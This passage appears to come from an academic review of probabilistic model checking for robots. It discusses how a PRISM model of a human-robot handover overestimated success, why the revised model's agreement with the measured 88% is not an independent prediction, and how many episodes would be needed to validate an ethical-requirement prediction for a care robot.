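Webster and colleagues found such an assumption in their own model. PRISM initially calculated a success probability of 0.999995 for the handover, but the robot succeeded in only 88 of 100 tests. They replaced their guesses about the sensors with the measured error rates, 7.1% for pressure and 3.1% for location, and the calculated probability was still almost 1.

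The model let the sensors retry until the robot gave up after 100 seconds, and it treated each reading as an independent chance to succeed. But a person who pulled too gently usually kept doing so, and the rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the probability fell to 0.900. Adding a 2% chance that the robot loses its grip lowered it to 0.882, and adding a rare software crash seen in simulation lowered it to 0.880.

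This agrees with the measured 88%, but it is not a successful prediction, because the sensor and grip failure rates come from the same 100 tests. Those tests had 12 failed handovers, caused by 2 grip failures, 7 pressure failures and 3 location failures. The agreement shows that the revised model combines the failures correctly, but the researchers would have had to run new tests with new people to find out whether it predicts anything. The experiment also measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it behaved ethically.

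In their rescue-robot study, Dennis and colleagues compared predicted and observed harm to people, but their model contained no perception errors. No published study seems to have compared how often a real agent breaks an ethical requirement with a model checker's prediction based on separately measured perception or translation errors. To make this comparison for the care robot, researchers would have to fix the prediction of 0.088 in advance and then observe new episodes. If the prediction is correct, 500 episodes would produce about 44 missing calls, and the observed rate would usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the prediction. They can't cause real distress, so they would have to hire actors or wait for distress to occur. At twelve episodes a year per resident, waiting would mean observing about 42 homes for a year, and someone other than the robot would have to record each case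 of distress.
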